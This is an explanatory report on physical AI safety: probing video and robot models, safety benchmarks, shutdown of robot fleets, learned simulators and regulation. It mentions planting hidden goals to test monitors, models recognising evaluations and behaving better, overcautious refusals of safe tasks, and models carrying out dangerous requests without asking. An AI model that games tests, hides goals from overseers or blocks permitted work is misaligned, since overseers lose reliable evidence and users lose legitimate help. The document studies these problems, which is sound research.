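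The assumptions are demanding. Klindt and colleagues also proved that the guarantee holds only for bell curves, among worlds that meet their general conditions (independence, an unchanging distribution and random noise added to each change). They argue that many important variables tend towards bell curves because they combine lots of small influences, but acknowledge that this isn't evidence. The height of Anna's glass fits a bell curve poorly, since the glass is nearly always on the table, on a shelf or in the sink. Its height also depends on its horizontal position, because the furniture is only in certain places.

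### When the data comes from an agent with a goal

Klindt and colleagues tested how much this matters with a simulated two-joint robot arm. They measured fit with R², the share of variation that a linear formula can explain. A value of 1 is perfect, and a negative value is worse than always guessing the average. When they drew the joint angles from bell curves, a linear formula predicted the representation from the angles with an R² of up to 0.95, and predicted the angles from the representation equally well.

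They then used recordings of an arm that had learned to reach targets. The table shows the results by the number of frames between the two images in each pair.

| Frames apart | Representation explained by the angles | First joint read from the representation | Second joint read from the representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.39 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 64 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

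In the best case, someone could still read both joints fairly well, but half of the variation in the representation was not a linear function of the angles. In the worst case, a linear formula couldn't recover the second joint. The recordings broke several assumptions at once, since the angles didn't follow bell curves and one joint changed faster than the other, so the experiment can't show which violation worsened the results most.

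This is a serious limitation for agents, because they mostly act to achieve goals. A robot that puts away glasses will record thousands of movements between the sink and the shelf and very few anywhere else. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data through exploration that resembles a random walk. This is easy in simulation, but a real robot moving its arm at random in Anna's kitchen would break glasses. They also suggest that including the robot's actions in training might remove the need for bell curves. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) lists newer theoretical work on models that include actions and on recovering physical dynamics from video.

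### What researchers find inside video models

Large video models don't seem to store physical variables as neatly as the theorem would allow. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) probed V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, a model trained to predict missing pixels. Probes could read speed from the earliest layers, but they could read the direction of movement only from about a third of the way through the network. At the same depth, probes began to distinguish possible from impossible events, with accuracy rising from about 50% to 85–95%. That test used the original IntPhys videos, so the shortcut that Villar-Corrales and colleagues found in them may have inflated the accuracy.

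The direction results come from separate videos of a rolling ball. Joseph and colleagues could read the direction accurately, but the information was spread over 40 to 50 dimensions. When they tried to change the direction by adjusting one dimension, the result was more than 80 degrees from their target, barely better than the 90 degrees expected by chance. Adjusting all the dimensions together reduced the error to less than half a degree.

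This doesn't contradict the theorem, because neither model used LeJEPA's training method and real videos don't meet the theorem's assumptions. People overseeing these models can read direction from them if they know to look for it and have examples with known directions. But they can't expect to find a single number that represents it, and editing it takes far more work than swapping "spider" for "ant". The probes also worked best in the middle layers, so someone who examined only the final output would miss some of the physics.

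### Do the words survive robot training?

Vision-language-action models are the best available test of what happens to a language model's readable concepts when the model learns from sensors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) examined π0, a predecessor of π0.5, and a similar model called OpenVLA, listing the tokens that neurons in each layer made more likely. Robot training had repurposed fewer than a quarter of the neurons for movement. Many of the others still favoured groups of related words, which is surprising because the trained models output only movements.

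Activating the neurons associated with some of these words also changed how the robot moved. A simulated arm controlled by OpenVLA moved about 28% further on average when the "fast" neurons were activated than when the "slow" ones were. People can therefore still find readable concepts in a model after robot training, at least if the model learned them from text first.

But reading the instruction inside a model doesn't always predict what the robot will do. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied five vision-language-action models and found that probes could identify the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy. Yet the models often ignored the instruction when the scene already suggested what to do. When the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts.

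To find out what did control the movement, Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5's internal activity during one task and inserted it into late layers of the network during another. In simulation, the arm followed the path from the first task 99.6% of the time. In tests with a real arm, they also moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres. The arm went to the old location in all 50 trials with the inserted activity, and to the object without it. This suggests that the late layers represent places to move to rather than objects to pick up. People can measure locations with instruments, so this part of the model may be easier to verify as geometry than as language. However, the researchers had trained these models further on small sets of tasks, and a more general model might follow instructions better.

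People could therefore probably still read some of what a model represents in words after sensory training. This should work best when the model is choosing what to do, especially if it has to write down its plan. π0.5 already writes down each smaller task before it moves, and the Jacobian lens shows words for what Claude recognises in images. Reading a model this way should work least well for grip, balance and timing, which language models rarely put into words. The bigger danger is that developers will stop requiring the model to write, because generating text is slow and robots have to react quickly.

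None of these studies compares how well a monitor catches misbehaviour before and after a language model learns from sensor data. Researchers could do this by planting the same hidden goal in two copies of a model, training one copy further on robot recordings, and testing whether that copy's chain of thought and the Jacobian lens still reveal the goal.

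## Testing, supervising and stopping AI that acts in the physical world

A person can usually read a chatbot's answer and ignore it if it's bad, but a robot's movement takes effect before anyone can review it. This makes the robot harder to test, supervise and stop, whether it learned mainly from text or from sensors.

### When the output is a movement

Many physical mistakes, such as scalding someone, are permanent. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research lab for physical AI safety, consider this the most dangerous property of AI that acts in the physical world. They add that the harm can come after the action, as when a robot hands a knife to a toddler. Software agents can also do permanent damage, for example by sending a confidential email, so the difference is one of degree.

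A robot's movements also follow each other too quickly for a person to approve each one. One of Google DeepMind's robot models outputs 50 commands a second, according to *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). A robot running that model would carry out 20 commands in the 0.4 seconds that Anna's glass takes to fall from the table.

Simple automatic checks are fast enough to run on every action. *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) presents robot-testing software that passes each action through "guards", which can change or reject it. One guard limits how far the arm can move in a single action. Such limits are useful because a model's actions can damage hardware, as happened in an earlier evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, which had to stop. But a guard that checks only distances would let a robot put a hot drink next to a child, as long as each movement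 stayed within the limit.

Stopping many robots is harder than stopping one. A company can withdraw a chatbot by switching it off on its own servers. But some robot models run on the robot itself and need no internet connection, such as the on-device model described in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). Alt and colleagues point out that shutting down a fleet may require visits to warehouses, hospitals and homes. A permanent connection would avoid the visits but create security and privacy risks.

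Suppose an update introduces a fault that injures someone once in a million tasks. If 100,000 robots each do 50 tasks a day, the fault will injure about five people a day. If 500 technicians can each disable eight robots a day, disabling them all will take 25 days. Even with injuries falling as more robots are disabled, about 60 people will be hurt in that time. A remote stop could prevent nearly all of these injuries, but stopping has risks too. For example, a robot that freezes while holding a pan over a flame will leave the pan heating until someone takes it.

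### The same instruction with a child in the room

Suppose Anna tells her robot, "Put my tea on the coffee table." The robot should do it if she is alone, but if a two-year-old is standing at the table, the same movement is dangerous because the child could pull the mug over. A safety filter that checks only the instruction can't distinguish these situations, because the words are identical.

For this reason, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond alignment* that robots need context-aware safeguards. Their co-author George Pappas explains in Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) that chatbots have learned to refuse generally harmful requests, but a robot has to recognise when a reasonable request becomes dangerous because of what is in the room.

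Refusing isn't a good solution here, since Anna still wants her tea. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, distinguish six responses, which would apply to the tea roughly as follows:

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| Anna is alone | Proceed |
| A toddler is standing at the table | Proceed with a constraint: put the mug out of the child's reach |
| The robot hears a child but can't see one | Ask Anna where the child is |
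| Some tea spills on the floor and nobody is near it | Recover: wipe it up and check that the floor is dry |
| Tea splashes the child | Get Anna immediately |
| A visitor tells the robot to throw the tea at someone | Refuse |

To choose correctly, the robot has to see the child, know that tea burns, predict that the child can reach the table, and act on this before it lets go of the mug. A text-trained model probably knows that tea burns, because people have written a great deal about burns. Seeing the child and judging her reach depend more on sensor data. Cameras and microphones also give people more ways to manipulate the robot, because anything it sees or hears can influence what it does.

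### Does safety training in text carry over?

Google DeepMind's report *Gemini Robotics* (2025) found "some initial assurances" that the safety standards of the company's other models also apply to its robot models. The evidence came from questions about pictures and injury reports. A model can answer such questions correctly and still act dangerously, so later tests did not rely on answers alone.

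*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents ASIMOV-2.0, a test based on reports from American emergency departments. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3% accuracy at identifying the most likely injury in written scenarios. With generated videos, accuracy was 27 percentage points lower for Claude and 40 for GPT-5, though Gemini's fell less. The models did even worse when they had to respect a particular robot's limits, for example by pointing only at objects it could safely lift. They pointed at a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

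Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last moment when someone could still prevent an injury were also inaccurate, with an average error of about 0.75 seconds, almost twice the time the glass takes to fall.

In *IS-Bench*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models plan housework in a simulator. A task counted as safe only if the model took each precaution at the right time, such as turning off the stove after cooking. They compared a general reminder to consider hazards with an instruction to list the risks before planning.

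| Model | General reminder: completed | General reminder: completed safely | Listing risks: completed | Listing risks: completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 33.8% | 53.8% | 33.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3% | 38.8% | 56.3% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 52.5% |

Lu and colleagues report that, across all the models, listing risks improved the handling of hazards by 9.3% on average and reduced task completion by 9.4%. The table shows that this tradeoff varied a lot between models. GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks and no more of them safely, while Gemini gained ten points in safety and lost about four in completion. When given the exact safety conditions to meet, GPT-4o and Gemini met more than 91% of them. The models could therefore follow most safety rules but often failed to detect that one applied.

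These models are old, but newer ones still have trouble. In *EmbodiSafety*, published in November 2026, Cui and colleagues showed models pictures from generated videos and asked them to choose one of the six responses, identify the risk and propose a suitable next step. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, did all three correctly in 56.1% of tasks with one picture and 61.5% of tasks with a sequence.

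Claude was more often overcautious than reckless. In the sequences, it went ahead without any precaution in 3.4% of the cases that called for caution, but it placed unnecessary restrictions on 42.1% of the safe tasks. If 10 of every 1,000 requests in Anna's home were dangerous, a robot with these rates would show some caution in nearly all 10, but it would also restrict about 417 of the 990 safe ones. Anna would probably look for a way to turn the safety features off. Everyday requests may be easier to judge than those in a safety test, so the number of unnecessary restrictions could be lower.

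Extra safety training can make a model hand more fixable problems to a person. When Cui and colleagues trained a small model on their own examples, its accuracy on sequences rose from 13.1% to 27.4%, but the share of fixable problems it handed to a person also rose, from 7.1% to 55.6%.

Models behave differently when they have to carry out a task instead of choosing from a list of responses. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, gave three OpenAI models control of a simulated robot arm and 17 requests that sounded harmless but were dangerous in the scene. In one, the model had to turn on a switch that powered a soldering iron lying on a wooden desk. Depending on the model and its settings, 71% to 100% of attempts ended in an unsafe state, and no model declined or asked for confirmation first. GPT-6 Astra's rate rose from 71% with little reasoning to 94% with a lot. Since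 it never refused, the lower rate reflects failure to carry out the task rather than caution.

In *EmbodiSafety*, the same model went ahead in only 7% of the sequences that called for caution. The tasks differ too much to compare these percentages directly, but when a list includes refusing and asking for information, the model can also tell from it that safety is at issue. Together with the results from *IS-Bench*, this suggests that models don't use everything they have learned about physical danger when they act.

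Leet and colleagues found a similar pattern with real robot arms. Four of the six models usually refused to stab a baby doll. But for three other dangerous instructions, including one to put a can of compressed air on a burner, no model refused any of them more than once in 20 trials. Safety training in text therefore seems to carry over much better when the action is obviously violent than when the danger comes from how ordinary objects behave.

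### How many real trials are enough?

*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) notes that researchers can't ethically or legally run tests in which a robot might injure someone. Even harmless tests are slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which 2,500 trials took 100 hours of human work.

If a robot has an accident with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of no accident in *n* trials is

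(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

To be 95% confident that a robot's accident rate per task is below *p*, testers need about 3/*p* trials without an accident. A robot with an accident rate of *p* would have only about a 5% chance of completing that many trials without one. After 2,500 accident-free trials, testers can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.12%. At that rate, a robot that does 50 tasks a day would have an accident roughly every 17 days.

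Showing that the accident rate is below one in a million would take about three million accident-free trials. At 25 trials an hour, this would take 120,000 hours, or 60 years of full-time work for one person. The testers might then have to start again, because *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) recommends retesting robots after each model update.

Language models could save time by judging recordings of the trials, but they are not yet reliable enough. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a study by Zhan and colleagues in which a language model used this way misjudged nearly 83% of unsafe sequences, either labelling them safe or identifying the wrong step as unsafe.

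### Testing robots in a learned simulator

Testers can use a world model in place of a real kitchen. The world model generates the pictures that the robot's cameras would show, the model that controls the robot responds with a command, and the world model generates the result. Testers can add a knife or a child to the scene without putting anyone in danger.

Google DeepMind adapted its video generator Veo to simulate robots and compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator correctly predicted which versions of a robot model would do better, although it underestimated how often they would succeed. The team also used it to look for unsafe behaviour and reproduced some of that behaviour on real robots. Finding failures is the strongest use of a learned simulator, because checking a failure it reveals is much easier than checking that it hasn't missed one.

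*RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports an impressive correlation of 0.989 between simulated and real results. But correlation only measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. If three robots cause accidents in 1%, 2% and 3% of real tasks, and a simulator shows 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though the simulator understates the accident rates tenfold.

Learned simulators can also turn failures into successes. *ProWorld* (2026) gives the example of a robot that misses an object, after which the generated video shows it lifting the object anyway. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared learned simulators with a conventional physics simulator and found that the earlier type followed roughly this formula:

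predicted success rate = 0.919 × actual success rate + 0.087.

A robot that always failed would appear to succeed 8.7% of the time. *DreamTrue*'s method reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

Ma and colleagues found that a simulator's value for testing depends more on whether it keeps responding correctly to the robot's commands over long sequences than on how realistic its images look. In their policy brief for Stanford, Zhang and colleagues conclude that no existing benchmark is adequate for approving world models for safety-critical uses. They describe a simulator that understates the risk of skidding in rain. A car trained in it learns to drive too fast, then passes its safety test in the same simulator.

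A simulator that ranks familiar robots correctly may still misjudge one that gets into new situations or exploits an error in the simulation, according to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026). Simulated tests usually restart after a failure, and *From bits to atoms* (2026) points out that this doesn't show whether a robot could recover from a real one.

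### Could a robot recognise a test?

A simulated test is also less informative if the model recognises it as a test and behaves better than usual. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should consider this result alongside the findings on the model's awareness of evaluations.

Alt and colleagues expect robot models to associate simulated images with testing very soon, so they plan to use real robots from the beginning. They base this prediction on language models and report no measurements from robots. Researchers could test it by varying how artificial the same scene looks and checking whether the robot is more careful when the scene looks more artificial. If it isn't, they could worry less about this problem, but they would still have to show that the simulator's physics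 was right.

### The record of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the best evidence that people can manage these difficulties. They act on sensor data, move fast enough to kill, and share the road with people who never agreed to a test. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for the self-driving company Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles driven by its cars with no one at the wheel to human driving. Their peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* found that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

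These large differences come from real streets instead of a simulator. But the distance driven is too short to show much about deaths alone. At the American average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect human drivers to cause about 0.7 deaths over that distance. By the same calculation as for household robots, it would take about 250 million miles without a death to show a lower death rate with 95% confidence.

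The record also doesn't show that the cars are safe because they learned from sensors. Waymo combines learned models with detailed maps and engineered safety checks, and it introduced its cars gradually in selected areas. Housework may be harder to make safe in some ways. Alt and colleagues note that a car mainly has to avoid touching things, while a household robot has to touch them constantly and do many more kinds of tasks. A car can also often slow down and stop in an uncertain situation, but a robot holding hot tea still has to put the cup down.

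Silver and Sutton suggest that a system could notice people's distress and adjust, which is another reason for optimism. Robots can already do something simpler. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the model stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and let it continue once the area was clear.

However, distress often comes after the harm, whereas measuring distance can warn the robot before contact. If Anna flinches when the robot passes close behind her, it can leave more room next time. If a child cries because the tea has burned her, it is too late for the robot to prevent the injury. Sensing distress is therefore most useful for small problems that people can put right.

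### What the rules require

Existing robot standards deal mainly with mechanical hazards. Jindal and colleagues cite ISO 10218-1:2025, which covers a broad range of physical hazards from industrial robots, and ISO/TS 15066:2016, which gives guidance on limiting power and force when robots work alongside people. Alt and colleagues argue that such rules focus on preventing forceful collisions, so most tasks involving contact still need fences or similar protection. Force limits also don't address hazards such as a robot putting hot tea within a toddler's reach.

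The European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess certain safety components whose behaviour changes through machine learning. The AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, which Alt and colleagues say include most advanced physical AI. They also say that developers lack good technical ways to meet the act's requirements for monitoring, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. Under the act's original text, the requirements for high-risk AI in products such as machinery would apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

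Google DeepMind's newest safety test, ASIMOV-Agentic, measures whether a model refuses unsafe commands and asks for help when it is unsure. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, argues that such a test can't certify a complete robot or determine what the robot may do at a particular site. In King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence*, researchers call for independent certification like that in aviation or medicine. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to keep requiring field tests until better methods exist, and to collect incident reports once robots are in use.

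It is also unclear who would pay for an injury. According to Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue*, the user, the robot's manufacturer and the AI developer could all share the blame, and product liability and consumer protection laws are still untested in these situations. The article recommends safety layers that work even when the AI is wrong.

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares safety layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. Layering works only if the holes don't line up. If three layers all rely on one camera that misses a child 5% of the time, they fail together in at least 5% of cases.

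Two new groups want to work on these problems. Bear Häon and Kaylene Stocking, who studied how words inside a robot model affect its movements, have launched the Physical AI Safety Institute to bring more people into the field. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson are starting Convergent Robotics, which will try to provoke dangerous behaviour in advanced models on real robots. They first have to work out how to build test environments that are realistic enough.
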